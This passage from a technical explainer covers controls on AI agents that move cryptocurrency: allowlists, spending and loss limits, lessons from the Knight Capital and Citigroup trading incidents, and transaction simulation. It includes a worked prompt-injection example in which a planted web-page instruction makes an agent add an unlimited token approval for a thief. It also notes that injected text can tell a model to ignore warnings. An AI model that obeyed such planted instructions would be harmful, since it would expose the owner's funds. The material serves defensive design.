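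The alternative is to put a rule in the wallet itself. Safe lets owners attach a contract that can block a transaction even after enough owners have signed it. Six months after the theft, Safe Foundation's *Guardrail* (2025) introduced such a contract for delegated calls. It keeps a list of permitted contracts and delays each later addition, for example by 24 hours, so that owners can notice and cancel a bad one. Removals take effect immediately.

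This would have made the theft harder but perhaps not impossible. Owners can detach such a contract with an ordinary signed transaction, as Safe shows in a tutorial. The attackers had deceived three people once and might have been able to do it twice, first to remove the check and then to take the money. A delay on removal would give the owners time to react, but it would also leave them stuck with a faulty check for longer.

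### Enforcing the list before signing

Turnkey applies its rules at signing. Each request enters an enclave, an isolated part of a processor that holds the key, evaluates the rules and produces the signature. Turnkey claims that even its own administrators and cloud provider cannot alter what happens inside. If so, an attacker who controls the agent's computer can send any request but cannot change the rules or read the key.

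The engine blocks any action that no rule allows, and a deny rule overrides an allow rule. According to Turnkey, however, an action bypasses all the rules if enough of the account's "root" users approve it. The company must therefore give its agent an ordinary user login, because if the agent logged in as a root user and the account required only one root user's approval, none of the company's rules would apply to it.

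Two features of Turnkey's rule language make deny rules less reliable than allow rules. Turnkey's engine skips any rule that causes an error, as Cedar does, so a faulty allow rule permits nothing, but a faulty deny rule fails to block the payments it was written to stop. The engine also evaluates "and" and "or" from left to right, unlike many programming languages. If a company wants to deny all payments to X, and payments to Y above 1,000 USDC, but writes "to X or to Y and above 1,000" without brackets, the engine denies only payments above 1,000 USDC to either recipient. Smaller payments to X can then pass if another rule allows them. The same mistake in an allow rule would refuse too many payments, which someone would soon notice.

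Turnkey cannot use numbers beyond 128 bits in a condition, and an unlimited approval is far larger than that. A rule that denies approvals above 5,000 USDC may therefore fail on an unlimited approval. The company should test that case or, better, write a rule that allows only small approvals to the exchange.

Changing a rule requires no blockchain transaction or network fee, but the company depends on Turnkey's servers. If they go down, the agent cannot sign and legitimate payments are delayed. If someone obtains a copy of the key, the rules no longer help, because the blockchain checks only the signature, not Turnkey's policies.

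### Enforcing the list on the blockchain

With Safe and Zodiac Roles, the agent has a key that is not one of the wallet's owner keys. The agent sends each request to the Roles contract, which checks the target, function and arguments and passes only permitted calls to the wallet. The rules still apply if someone steals the agent's key. As Gnosis Guild's *Zodiac Roles Modifier* explains, the owner can also choose, for each contract and function, whether the agent may send ether and whether it may make delegated calls.

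Gnosis Guild's *Zodiac Introduction* uses the term "owner" for the address that can edit a module's rules. The owner is typically a wallet with several signers or a contract that carries out votes. Each rule change is a blockchain transaction with a fee, and the checks raise the fee for every payment because the network has to run them.

Roles restricts only the accounts that the owner has assigned to a role. The wallet's owners can still act directly, so Roles would not have blocked the transaction that Bybit's owners signed. For the same reason, a fault in Roles need not lock up the money. A check attached to the whole wallet is riskier, because a faulty one can lock all the funds, as Safe's *Add a transaction guard* warns. Such a check may also miss the agent's payments, since Safe has a separate setting for checking transactions that arrive through a module, described in *setModuleGuard*.

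Some wallets use session keys, which are temporary keys that a wallet accepts only for certain actions. Ethereum's *ERC-7579*, a standard for add-on modules, defines a "validator" module that checks whether a transaction is valid. Such a module can accept the agent's key for payments to A and B and reject it for everything else. Session keys are an alternative to Roles for wallets built on ERC-4337. Roles would need a major reworking to support those wallets, according to *OBRA update*, a progress report on Safe's forum.

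The MetaMask wallet lets an owner sign a delegation that states what the agent may do. To act, the agent presents the delegation to a contract called the Delegation Manager. According to MetaMask, the contract checks the signature, confirms that the owner has not disabled the delegation, and then runs a small program for each limit. Each program receives the call data before the payment executes, so it can check the function and the arguments.

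| | Turnkey | Safe with Zodiac Roles | MetaMask delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can change the rules | Users with permission to do so, or enough root users | The module's owner | The account's owner |
| Cost of a change | No network fee | Network fee | No network fee to sign a delegation; a fee to disable one |
| If the provider's servers fail | The agent cannot sign | The rules keep working | The rules keep working |
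| If the checking code has a bug | The provider can update it | The owners must install a replacement | The owner must disable the delegation and sign another |

The company could sensibly use both kinds of list. A signing service is convenient for the supplier list, which changes often. A short list in the wallet contract, covering the exchange and any delegated calls, would still limit the damage if the signing service failed to enforce its rules.

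### Permitted contracts whose code can change

An allowlist names an address, but the code behind an address can change. Many contracts are proxies, which keep a permanent address and hold the money but run code from a second contract. If the proxy is upgradeable, as USDC's is, whoever controls it can switch it to different code. After an upgrade, a call with the same target, selector and arguments still passes the guard, even if "swap" now sends the proceeds to a stranger.

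Estimates of how common upgradeable proxies are vary widely. *A Large-Scale Exploratory Study on the Proxy Pattern in Ethereum* (Ebrahimi, Adams et al., 2025) found that 14.2% of 50 million Ethereum contracts were proxies as of September 2022, but many proxies are cheap-to-deploy copies of another contract and cannot be upgraded. *Immutable in Principle, Upgradeable by Design* (2024) puts upgradeable proxies at 3% of 44 million contracts. *Demystifying the Characteristics for Smart Contract Upgrades* (2024) reports that 6.4% of 692,369 Ethereum contracts with published source code were labeled as proxies on the website Etherscan. Estimates also depend on the detection method. *A Comprehensive Survey of Upgradeable Smart Contract Patterns* (2023) reports that about 70% of the contracts an earlier tool had flagged as upgradeable proxies were false positives.

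The 3% figure probably understates the risk to a company like the one in the example. It covers all deployed contracts, including the many that nobody uses, and Ebrahimi and colleagues found that people use proxies more actively than other contracts. *Characterizing Ethereum Upgradable Smart Contracts and Their Security Implications* (2024) removed duplicates from a collection of 60 million contracts and still found 43,650 upgradeable proxies, which held more than 736,000 ether and had taken part in 51 million transactions. It also counted 20,591 contracts that get their code through a shared intermediate contract, so a single change can affect many addresses. None of these studies measured what share of the contracts on companies' allowlists are upgradeable.

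A guard can detect some upgrades. Proxies that follow EIP-1967, the most common standard for upgradeable proxies, store the address of their current code in a fixed storage slot. The guard can record that address when the company approves the exchange and refuse further swaps if the address changes. Someone then has to review every legitimate upgrade, including urgent security fixes, before the agent can trade again.

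A contract can also be dangerous without changing. In 2021 attackers took more than $610 million from Poly Network, which moved assets between blockchains, by exploiting a flaw in its contracts. They forged messages that the contracts accepted, so a customer whose careful allowlist included Poly Network could still have lost money already deposited there. The theft is therefore a poor argument for rules at signing, though Turnkey presents it as one.

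### Keeping the list up to date

Old permissions tend to stay on a list after anyone needs them, and each one is another way to lose money. The ENS endowment, which uses Zodiac Roles to limit what its manager karpatkey can do, revises its list regularly. coltron.eth's *Endowment permissions to karpatkey* proposed the eighth update, which would disable an old version of the Roles module, remove permission to claim and transfer one token, and add permission to trade two others. The change required a discussion, an outside review and an on-chain vote. That process makes it hard for one person to add a bad entry unnoticed, but it is slow.

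Conversely, the guard refuses an honest service until someone adds it to the list. With Guardrail's example delay, a new contract for delegated calls would then wait another day. The guard also blocks payments to a supplier's new address, even if the change is real. It cannot distinguish the supplier from a thief posing as the supplier, so whoever updates the list should confirm the new address through a contact the company already had, rather than through the invoice that announced it.

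## Limits on amount, frequency and total loss

An allowlist of recipients controls where money can go, but not how much. The company's agent could pay the same invoice from supplier A a hundred times, and the allowlist would permit every payment. Preventing this takes a limit on each payment, on the total over a period, on the number of payments, or on the money the agent has lost so far. The last three depend on a record of earlier transactions, and errors in that record can make the limit ineffective.

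### Circle's four caps

Circle's wallet for agents has limits per transaction, day, week and month. An owner who sets custom limits must set all four, and no limit may be larger than the one for the next longer period. If the owner sets none, the agent can move up to 100 USDC a month. Changing a limit requires a one-time code sent by email, which gives little protection if the agent can read that mailbox.

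Suppose the company sets caps of 2,000 USDC per payment, 5,000 per day, 10,000 per week and 20,000 per month. Someone who controls the agent can still take 5,000 USDC a day in several payments. Without the weekly and monthly caps, they would empty the 50,000 USDC wallet in ten days. The weekly cap stops the theft after two days for that week, and the monthly cap limits the month's loss to 20,000 USDC.

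Circle counts a token approval at its full amount when the agent submits it. Under these caps, Circle would refuse an approval for 5,000 USDC, and an approval for 2,000 would count as 2,000 toward the daily cap even if the swap takes only 1,500. This is the right choice, because the exchange can collect the rest later without another check by Circle. For the same reason, the caps don't limit spending under approvals that the wallet granted earlier. They also cover only USDC and EURC, Circle's euro stablecoin, so they would not limit how much WETH the agent sends.

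### Spending twice around midnight

Under a cap of $1,000 per calendar day, an agent can spend $1,000 at 23:58 and another $1,000 at 00:02, for a total of $2,000 in four minutes.

A rolling window avoids this by adding up the payments of the previous 24 hours. At 00:02 that total is already $1,000, so the guard refuses any further payment until 23:58 that evening. A rolling window never lets through more than the cap in a period of its own length, whereas a fixed window can let through twice that amount.

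The fixed window is simpler to build because it needs only one running total and the date of the last reset, while an exact rolling window needs the time and amount of every recent payment. Storing that extra data in a smart-contract wallet costs network fees. A compromise is to keep hourly totals and check the sum of the current hour and the previous 24 against the cap. This keeps spending within the cap over any 24 hours, but it can count a payment for up to an hour too long. A company that prefers the fixed window can set the cap at half of what it is willing to lose overnight.

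Rate limits restrict the number of transactions in a given period, such as three payments an hour, rather than the amount of money. They mostly give someone time to notice a problem. If each payment is capped at 2,000 USDC and someone takes two hours to react, a limit of three payments an hour allows a loss of up to 12,000 USDC.

Software can do far more damage, and do it much faster, without a rate limit. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) gives the example of a faulty trading program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody notices for two minutes, the program will have sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

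### Two requests at the same moment

If an agent with a $1,000 cap makes two $600 requests at almost the same time, both could succeed, depending on how the guard updates its total.

| Step | Check first, record later | Check and reserve together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Request 1 reads a total of $0 | Request 1 reads $0 and reserves $600 |
| 2 | Request 2 also reads $0 | Request 2 reads $600 and fails |
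| 3 | Both requests pass | Request 1 goes ahead |
| Money spent | $1,200 | $600 |

The first method can also record the wrong total. If two requests each record a new total of $0 + $600, the guard's record shows $600 after $1,200 has left the wallet, and the agent can spend another $400.

Making the check and the reservation atomic solves this, which means no other request can read or change the total between them. AESP reserves the amount of each payment when it approves the payment. A wallet contract gets this protection automatically, because Ethereum executes transactions one after another. A guard that runs on several servers needs a total that all of them share.

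If a payment fails, the guard should release the money it reserved, but only after confirming the failure. A signed transaction can wait in the network for a long time and then execute. If the guard releases a $600 reservation after ten minutes and approves a replacement payment, both payments may go through. Keeping the reservation until the first transaction can no longer execute is safer, though a stuck payment then blocks legitimate ones.

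### Small losses that add up

Trading agents need a different kind of limit, because most of the money they spend comes back as another asset. Suppose a rule refuses any swap that would lose more than $200 compared with the market price. The agent swaps 5,000 USDC for WETH worth $4,820. The $180 loss is within the limit, so the rule allows this swap and every later one with the same loss.

A loss budget of $5,000 stops this slow drain. After 27 such trades the agent has lost $4,860. The 28th would raise the total to $5,040, so the guard blocks it.

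To do this, the guard must estimate the loss before the trade. If it counts only past losses, the total is $4,860, still below $5,000, so it allows the 28th trade. Before each trade, it could instead reserve $200, the most a trade can lose under the other rule. That also admits 27 trades and refuses the 28th.

A spending cap is a poor substitute for a loss budget. The 27 trades move $135,000 in total and lose less than $5,000, so a cap low enough to prevent the loss would also stop most normal trading. But a loss budget requires a trustworthy market price, and the owner must decide whether gains add to the budget. If they do, an agent with a $5,000 budget that makes $3,000 in the morning can lose $8,000 in the afternoon.

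### A gate that shrinks orders

A guard can also reduce a request instead of refusing it. *Execution Is the New Attack Surface* (Borjigin, Stadnyk and colleagues, 2026) proposes Survivability-Aware Execution, a gate between a trading agent and a cryptocurrency exchange that allows, shrinks or blocks each order. The gate is for perpetual futures, contracts that follow an asset's price and have no expiry date. Traders often buy them with borrowed money.

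In one example, an agent requests a position with five times leverage, meaning the position is five times as large as the money behind it. The request would use 50% of the agent's normal size budget and accept a price up to 0.8% worse than expected. The market is unusually volatile, and the request comes from an add-on of doubtful origin. The gate reduces the leverage to one, the size to 20% and the price tolerance to 0.3%, then makes the agent wait two minutes before its next order.

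The gate multiplies default limits by fractions that reflect the market, the state of the account and the trust level of the request's source. In the example, it multiplies a default position size of 1 by 0.5 for the market and 0.4 for low trust, which gives 20%. It multiplies a default leverage of 3 by one third for the market and one half for low trust, which gives 0.5, then raises the result to the minimum of 1. The market fraction alone would have given a limit of 1, so low trust did not change the leverage limit.

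Borjigin and colleagues tested the gate on historical prices of bitcoin and ether futures from the exchange Binance, at 15-minute intervals from 1 September to 1 December 2025. A simulator calculated fees, price slippage and margin, and the researchers mixed forbidden orders in with the strategy's normal ones. They compared the gate with having no gate and with conventional fixed limits on leverage, position size and order rate, combined with a stop-loss rule that closes losing positions.

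| Version | Largest fall from a peak | Attacks that got through | Legitimate orders blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 46.4% | 100% | 0% |
| Conventional fixed limits | 11.8% | 88.5% | 1.1% |
| Limits that adapt to conditions | 3.3% | 76.0% | 0% |
| Adaptive limits and waiting times | 3.6% | 75.9% | 0% |
| Full gate, including trust in the source | 3.2% | 72.8% | 0% |

Conventional limits accounted for about four-fifths of the full gate's reduction in the largest fall. Adapting the limits to conditions helped further, but the waiting times and the trust score added almost nothing on this measure.

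Most attacks still got through the full gate. Borjigin and colleagues explain that many of these were permissible requests that were harmful in context, and that the gate tended to shrink ambiguous orders instead of blocking them. This explanation fits poorly with their definition of a successful attack. They count an attack as successful only if the order that reaches the exchange breaks a rule, and a gate that enforced all its rules should have let no such order through.

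The losses were also smaller partly because the gate made a losing strategy trade less. The strategy lost money on average both without a gate and with the full one. The study did not compare the gate with simply making every order smaller. The zero in the last column also excludes legitimate orders that the gate shrank, which can cost a trader money even though the orders went through.

In a replay, prices are already fixed, so the agent's orders cannot move the market and other traders cannot react to them. The attacks were scripted orders inserted directly into the stream, so the test did not cover attackers who deceive a language model or adapt to the gate's refusals. The prices were also 15 minutes apart, which makes the test a poor measure of the value of a two-minute wait. The three lead authors work for True Trading, a trading firm, and the evidence covers only two assets over three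 months. The evidence supports putting limits on trading agents, but only weakly supports choosing this gate over a simpler one.

### The rule for US brokers

Securities regulators faced a similar problem when trading programs became faster than the people supervising them. Some brokers let customers send orders to an exchange under the broker's identifier, bypassing the broker's systems. The broker was legally responsible for these orders but might not know about them until they had executed. Some brokers relied on the customer's assurance that it had suitable controls.

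The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in 2010. The rule's text, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), requires controls reasonably designed to reject an order before it reaches the market if:

- it would take the customer or the broker above a total credit or capital limit set in advance;
- its price or size is out of range, alone or together with other orders over a short period;
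- it appears to duplicate another order.

These controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", so the customer whose program sends the orders cannot also run the limits on it. A broker may, by written contract, assign certain legal compliance checks, but not the financial limits, to a customer that is itself a registered broker. The original broker remains responsible for the result. It must review the whole system at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that the system complies.

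Brokers can still fail to understand limits they nominally control. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers, reports in *Market Access* that some firms relied on outside suppliers' tools without knowing how they worked, and that some were unsure what their own limits were. A company that leaves its agent's caps at a wallet provider's defaults could easily be in the same position.

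### Knight Capital's missing limit

The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how the broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after a software error on 1 August 2012, about a year after brokers first had to comply with the rule.

Knight's order router split each customer order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. When Knight updated the router, a technician missed one of its eight servers, which still contained code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. That code originally counted the shares already bought or sold and stopped when an order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter without retesting the old code. On 1 August the new software's settings activated the old code, which kept sending orders because it could no longer detect when an order was complete.

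While processing 212 customer orders, a Knight Capital server sent out millions of orders in about 45 minutes, which produced four million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of some stocks it did not want and owing about $3.15 billion of others.

Knight's checks ran before orders reached the router, so they examined only 212 ordinary orders. The unwanted trades accumulated in an account whose $2 million limit was not connected to any control that could stop an order. Staff could see the position growing on a monitoring screen, but the screen did not display the limits, gave no automatic alerts and lagged during heavy trading. Knight's limits for its trading groups also did not count orders that had not yet executed, much like a guard that does not reserve money for pending payments.

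While trying to fix the problem, Knight's staff made it worse by removing the new software from the seven servers that were working, which then started running the old code as well. An automatic stop at $2 million would not have required anyone to understand the fault. Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

An agent system would make the equivalent mistake if it checked the tool call but let the software behind it retry without a limit. One approved payment could then become hundreds. The system has to total spending after the last component that can create a transaction.

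### Citigroup's 711 warnings

On 2 May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but typed 58 million into the quantity field instead of the value field. The system created an order to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies. According to the UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader checked one field that should have shown the total. The price feed for that field was down, so the system used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000, which looked right.

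Citigroup had two kinds of limit. A hard block stops an order, and the trader cannot override it. A soft block displays a warning that the trader can dismiss. One order produced 711 alerts in a single window, with only the first 18 visible without scrolling. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises large UK financial firms, reports that 65 of the alerts were hard blocks.

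The trader dismissed all the soft warnings at once without scrolling through the list. A final window then showed a total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

| What happened to the order | Companies' shares | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader entered it | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks stopped part of it | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trading system did not accept another part | 7 | $7 billion |
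| Automatic controls suspended more during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
| The rest could trade until the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The trader noticed the error and cancelled after about 14 minutes. By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares, and the incident cost it $48 million. The two regulators fined it a total of about £62 million.

The hard block on value was $2 billion for each company's shares, so an order for 349 companies could approach $698 billion without triggering it. Citigroup also had a $100 million limit on the whole order, but it was only a soft block, and its warning did not show the order's value because the price feed was down. The bank's New York desk had had a hard block on total value since 2013, and the FCA concluded that a similar one in London would have prevented the incident.

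The difference between warning and blocking matters even more for an agent. If a guard returns a warning and lets the agent continue, the warning is just more text for the model to interpret, and an attacker can inject an instruction to ignore it. A limit therefore has to block the payment or hold it for a person to review.

### How tight to set a limit

A lower limit reduces the largest possible loss but blocks more legitimate payments. Suppose the company's agent makes 40 payments a month, at most three a day. Thirty are for 1,200 USDC or less, eight are between 1,200 and 2,000, and two are for 4,000.

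| Cap per payment | Largest loss in a day | Legitimate payments refused in a month |
|---|---|---|
| 1,200 USDC | 3,600 USDC | 10 |
| 2,000 USDC | 6,000 USDC | 2 |
| 4,000 USDC | 12,000 USDC | 0 |

The middle option is probably best if an employee can approve the two large payments. The lowest cap cuts the worst-case loss by another 2,400 USDC but requires five times as many approvals, and an employee who constantly has to approve routine payments may stop reading them carefully.

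Setting a limit is harder for a trading desk because legitimate orders vary so much in size. After the error, Citigroup introduced a hard block in London on whole orders above $4 billion. That would have stopped the $444 billion order, but the limit is 69 times what the trader meant to sell, so an order ten times the intended size would still pass. Borjigin and colleagues faced the same choice when they tuned their gate, and accepted settings that blocked up to 20% of legitimate orders and let through up to 80% of attacks. That is a very loose standard for security.

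Limits also tend to loosen over time. One of Citigroup's controls suspended trading in a share after its price moved by 5%. Staff raised the threshold to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and nobody reviewed it until after the error more than two years later. FINRA tells brokers to make sure they reverse temporary changes. For an agent's wallet, the easiest way to do this is to give every increase an expiry date when someone approves it.

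## Simulating a transaction before signing it

Allowlists and spending limits check a transaction's instructions. This is enough for a plain payment, whose call data contains the recipient and the amount. But the call data for a swap does not contain the amount of WETH the company will receive, and a router may make further calls that the call data does not list. Simulating the transaction on a copy of the blockchain provides these details.

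Simulation works because, as Algithami points out, Ethereum executes transactions deterministically. The same transaction always has the same result if the starting state and block details are the same. A simulation can still be wrong if the state changes before the real transaction executes.

### From a transaction to its effects

When the company's agent proposes a swap, the guard can simulate it in six steps:

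1. Take the exact transaction that the wallet will sign and choose a starting state, usually the latest block.
2. Read the wallet's balances and token approvals in that state.
3. Execute the transaction on a temporary copy, with the company's wallet as the sender. This does not require a signature.
4. Read the new balances, the event logs and the call trace.
5. List the effects, which are the changes to the wallet's balances, its approvals and its ownership of contracts.
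6. Discard the copy and compare the effects with the company's rules.

Event logs are short records that contracts write as they run. When USDC moves, for example, the USDC contract writes a "Transfer" log with the sender, the recipient and the amount. A call trace is a tree of every call in the transaction, including those that contracts make to each other.

A guard needs more than one of these sources. Balances show how much the wallet lost but not who received it, and they do not change when the wallet grants an approval. Logs record both recipients and approvals, but each contract writes its own logs, so a malicious contract can log a transfer that never happened. The guard should rely on a log only if it comes from a token contract that the company trusts.

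### Simulation on Ethereum

Guards usually send simulation requests to a node, a computer that stores the blockchain's state and can execute transactions against it. The simplest request is eth_call, which executes one call and returns only its return value, according to *eth Namespace*, part of the documentation for the widely used node program Geth. For the payment of 1,200 USDC to supplier A, the return value is "true". It would also be "true" if an injected instruction had replaced A's address with a thief's. A guard can therefore use eth_call to predict whether a payment will fail, but not to find out where the money goes.

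A newer Ethereum request, *eth_simulateV1*, executes a series of calls, each starting from the state that the previous one left. For each call, it returns the logs, whether the call succeeded and how much computation it used. The guard can therefore simulate an approval and then the swap that depends on it. If the exchange did not yet have the approval, the swap would fail when simulated alone. The guard can also measure token balances by reading the wallet's balance from the USDC contract before and after the swap. Some software libraries do this work for developers. For example, viem's *simulateCalls* uses eth_simulateV1 and can report changes in assets.

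The default settings of eth_simulateV1 are not safe enough for a guard. Ether transfers do not normally produce logs, so ether can leave the wallet without appearing in the results unless the request sets the traceTransfers option. Another option makes the node apply most of the network's normal validity checks, but not signature checks. Without that option, a payment can succeed in simulation even if the wallet cannot afford the fee.

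A request can also override parts of the state, for example by giving an account more money or replacing a contract's code. Overrides are useful for testing, but an agent that could add them could make a malicious contract look harmless, so the guard should write the request itself.

Geth can also trace a simulated transaction. Geth's *Built-in tracers* describes one tracer that returns the tree of calls, with the type, target, ether and call data of each. Another compares the state before and after the transaction, including ether balances, contract code and storage, where contracts keep their data. This comparison is the most complete record but the hardest to interpret, because storage consists of numbered slots with raw values. A guard needs USDC's storage layout to identify one of its slots as an approval.

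The guard also has to handle empty slots. Geth leaves them out of the "before" half of the comparison, so a first approval for a new address appears only in the "after" half. A guard that compared only the slots present in both halves would miss that approval, which is the kind a thief needs.

In the Bybit theft, a list of balance changes would have been empty, but a full trace would have included the delegated call, and a state comparison would have shown that the call changed the wallet's own storage.

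### Simulation on Solana

Solana's equivalent, simulateTransaction, takes a complete transaction instead of a list of calls. According to Solana, the response can include SOL and token balances before and after the simulation, so a guard does not have to reconstruct them from logs. It can also include calls from one program to another, but only on request. Turnkey's rules for top-level transfers cannot check these calls.

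Solana's equivalent of a token approval makes another address a "delegate" for a token account. The balance entries have no field for the delegate, so the guard must separately request the account's contents. The node can return these contents in readable form for common programs, including the standard token program, but for other programs the guard must decode the raw data itself.

The node uses finalised state by default, which is the most secure but slightly old. The caller can request the newest state instead, although the network may still drop the block it came from. The newest state usually gives a better estimate of a swap's price.

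### A swap with a hidden approval

Suppose the company has raised its limit to 10,000 USDC per swap, and the agent proposes to swap that amount for WETH. The price is 2,500 USDC per WETH and the exchange charges 0.3%, so the company should receive 3.988 WETH. The wallet bundles three calls into one transaction. The first approves the exchange to spend 10,000 USDC, and the second makes the swap. The third, which the agent added because of an instruction planted in a web page, approves an unknown address to spend unlimited USDC.

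| Effect on the wallet | Before | After | The company's rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USDC balance | 50,000 | 40,000 | Falls by at most 10,000 | Pass |
| WETH balance | 0 | 3.988 | Rises by at least 3.95 | Pass |
| USDC the exchange may take | 0 | 0 | At most 10,000 | Pass |
| USDC the unknown address may take | 0 | Unlimited | Only the exchange may gain an approval | Refuse |
| Owners and code of the wallet | Original | Unchanged | No change | Pass |

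The exchange's approval ends at zero because the swap used all of it. If an address may take more of a token from the wallet after the simulation than before, that address must be on the company's list of spenders, and the new amount must be within the limit for that spender and token. Here the approved amount rises from 0 to 2²⁵⁶ − 1 for an address that is not on the list, so the guard rejects the whole transaction. The agent can then propose the swap again without the third call.

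The balance changes alone look fine because the company gets a fair price. A guard that checked nothing else would leave the remaining 40,000 USDC exposed to the thief.

A call-data rule could also catch this approval if the guard knew how to decode the batch. A rule on effects is more robust because it does not depend on how the transaction is written. *WalletProbe* (Hu, He and Wang, 2025) tested 39 popular browser extensions, 34 wallets and five separate transaction checkers. Twenty-nine failed to warn about some approvals, including 26 that missed approvals made through less common functions. Twenty extensions warned about one form of unlimited approval but not about another with the same effect. A guard that reads the resulting approval from the simulated state would treat the two forms alike.

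### Rules, models and people as reviewers

Once the guard has a list of effects, something or someone has to judge it.

| Reviewer | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | Gives the same answer every time, almost instantly | Covers only effects that somebody anticipated |
| Second language model | Can compare the effects with what the user asked for | Can make mistakes or follow text planted in the material it reads |
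| Person | Can check facts elsewhere, for example by phoning supplier A | Is slow and may stop reading after many routine requests |

A fixed rule is the best check against the unlimited approval, because no legitimate payment by this company needs one. It is less useful if the user asked the agent to buy 1,000 USDC of WETH and the agent proposes 10,000, which is still within the limit. A second model could detect the mismatch, but the simulation's output can contain text that strangers wrote, such as a token's name, which can include an instruction to the model.

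These weaknesses are a reason to apply the rules first and let the model only refuse a transaction or send it to a person. If the model cannot overrule a refusal, an attacker who deceives the model can at most obtain a transaction that the rules already permitted.

*ChainClaw* (2026) proposes an agent system that must simulate every action that changes the blockchain before taking it. If the outcome looks unsafe, the system returns the task to the agent's reasoning component, which makes a new plan. Otherwise, the user gets a plain-language preview of the expected result and the estimated fee.

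Automatic replanning helps when a swap fails for a technical reason. But it also gives an agent that keeps trying to finish its task many chances to find a harmful transaction that passes the guard's checks, so the guard should limit the number of attempts. The component that writes the preview also creates a problem by combining the simulated outcome with the agent's stated intention. Kodathala and colleagues' experiment with model approvers suggests that the preview would be safer if it kept the agent's explanation separate from the simulated outcome.

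### MetaMask's Agent Wallet

MetaMask launched a wallet for AI agents in June 2026. Blockhead's *MetaMask launches agentic wallet* (2026) lists its security checks for transactions on Ethereum and eight other blockchains. The agent sends requests such as "swap 0.1 ETH to USDC" through a command-line program. MetaMask describes three steps before a supported transaction reaches the blockchain:

1. A simulation lists the balance changes, approvals and fees.
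2. Software from Blockaid, a security company, scans the transaction for signs of theft.
3. MetaMask submits the transaction by a route meant to stop other traders from profiting by placing their own transactions around it.

Where possible, the wallet combines an approval and a trade into one batch, so both succeed or both fail. This also leaves no time for someone to exploit the approval before the trade.

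The owner chooses between two modes, which MetaMask's *Trading modes* compares.

| Check | Guard Mode | Beast Mode |
|---|---|---|
| Scan for threats | Yes | Yes |
| Allowlists of networks, addresses and token recipients | Yes | No |
| Limit on money leaving in any 24 hours | Yes | No |
| Human approval for malicious or risky transactions | Yes | Yes |
| Human approval for anything outside the allowlists | Yes | No |

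In Beast Mode, the scanner would be the only automatic barrier to the hidden approval. A scanner that relies on known signs of theft could miss an address the thief created that morning. In Guard Mode, the allowlists might stop the approval, but the company should test whether they cover addresses that may take money later as well as those that receive it now.

MetaMask's descriptions of these checks are not entirely consistent. The overview calls the three steps mandatory, but *Architecture* says the service "may simulate" a transaction. The overview also says malicious transactions are rejected automatically, while the page on trading modes says they wait for a person to approve or reject them. A company that relies on automatic rejection should therefore test it. The approval request may also arrive by email, so the agent must not have access to the mailbox, as with Circle's emailed codes.

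These modes apply only if MetaMask's servers hold the key in an isolated environment. An owner can instead supply an existing recovery phrase, the list of words from which a wallet derives its keys. The key is then controlled locally, and an agent that could read the phrase could avoid the checks by signing transactions with other software.

MetaMask says that, under the terms of a subscription service, it covers losses of up to $10,000 a month on eligible transactions that its checks marked as safe. That would cover at most a quarter of the 40,000 USDC that the hidden approval exposes. MetaMask also says the scanner has been used on millions of transactions, which shows heavy use but does not measure accuracy. Consensys' *MetaMask adds privacy preserving security alerts* (2023), which announced MetaMask's earlier alerts from Blockaid, presents preventing billions of dollars in thefts as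 an aim, not a measured result.

### What a simulation can miss

A list of effects includes only the assets that the simulator can track. Suppose the company has lent USDC through a lending contract that records the loan in its own storage, not as a token. A transaction could assign the loan to a thief without changing any of the wallet's token balances. A state comparison would include the changed slot, but the guard could not interpret the change without a decoder for that contract. A stricter guard could refuse any transaction that changes storage in a contract outside the company's list, but it would also block some legitimate swaps that use a new contract.

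Signed messages such as permits are a bigger gap, because the agent submits no transaction for the guard to simulate. Signed offers to sell NFTs, tokens that each represent a unique item, carry the same risk. Hu and colleagues found that 34 of the 39 extensions failed to warn about at least some offers at absurdly low prices. They also found 31,708 past transactions that sold NFTs for less than $0.10, although some may have been deliberate. Twelve extensions would sign a bare hash without warning the user. A guard therefore needs separate rules for messages and should refuse any format it cannot decode.

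The result also depends on who runs the simulation. Tenderly, a company that simulates transactions for other developers, offers a version of eth_simulateV1 that differs from the official one. According to Tenderly's *eth_simulateV1*, this version rejects requests for ether-transfer logs and for the normal validity checks. If a guard written for Geth responded to the error by repeating the request without those options, it would get a result that looked valid but didn't log the ether leaving the wallet.

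A dishonest or hacked provider could return a false result. The company can reduce this risk by running its own node, or by using two providers and refusing the transaction if their results differ. Running its own node would also keep its planned transactions private. Consensys noted in 2023 that most wallets sent users' transactions to a third party for checking, and that party could learn about a large trade before it happened.

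An accurate simulation can also lead to a bad decision. A fake investment service can accept 10,000 USDC and return 10,000 of its own tokens, just as a real one would, and then refuse to redeem them. The simulation correctly shows both transfers, but the company still needs to know whether the new tokens are worth anything.

Some contracts have also behaved differently under simulation than on the blockchain. After Hu and colleagues reported this weakness, MetaMask and Rabby, another wallet, stopped displaying simulated results for transactions that depend on values their simulators cannot predict. An automatic guard that receives no result should refuse the transaction or ask a person, and should never treat the missing result as an empty list of effects.

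### Tests of accuracy

There is little independent evidence on how accurate simulators and scanners are. Hu and colleagues compared simulated and real results for the ten extensions in their test that had a simulator. In all ten, the results could differ if another transaction changed the relevant state earlier in the same block. The researchers counted affected extensions rather than affected transactions, so their finding does not give the chance that a particular simulation will be wrong.

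The same test found at least three weaknesses in every extension, with an average of 4.9. Developers had fixed 26 of the reported problems by the time the study appeared in April 2025. The researchers tested MetaMask's browser wallet more than a year before its agent wallet came out, so the results are only a rough guide to the agent wallet.

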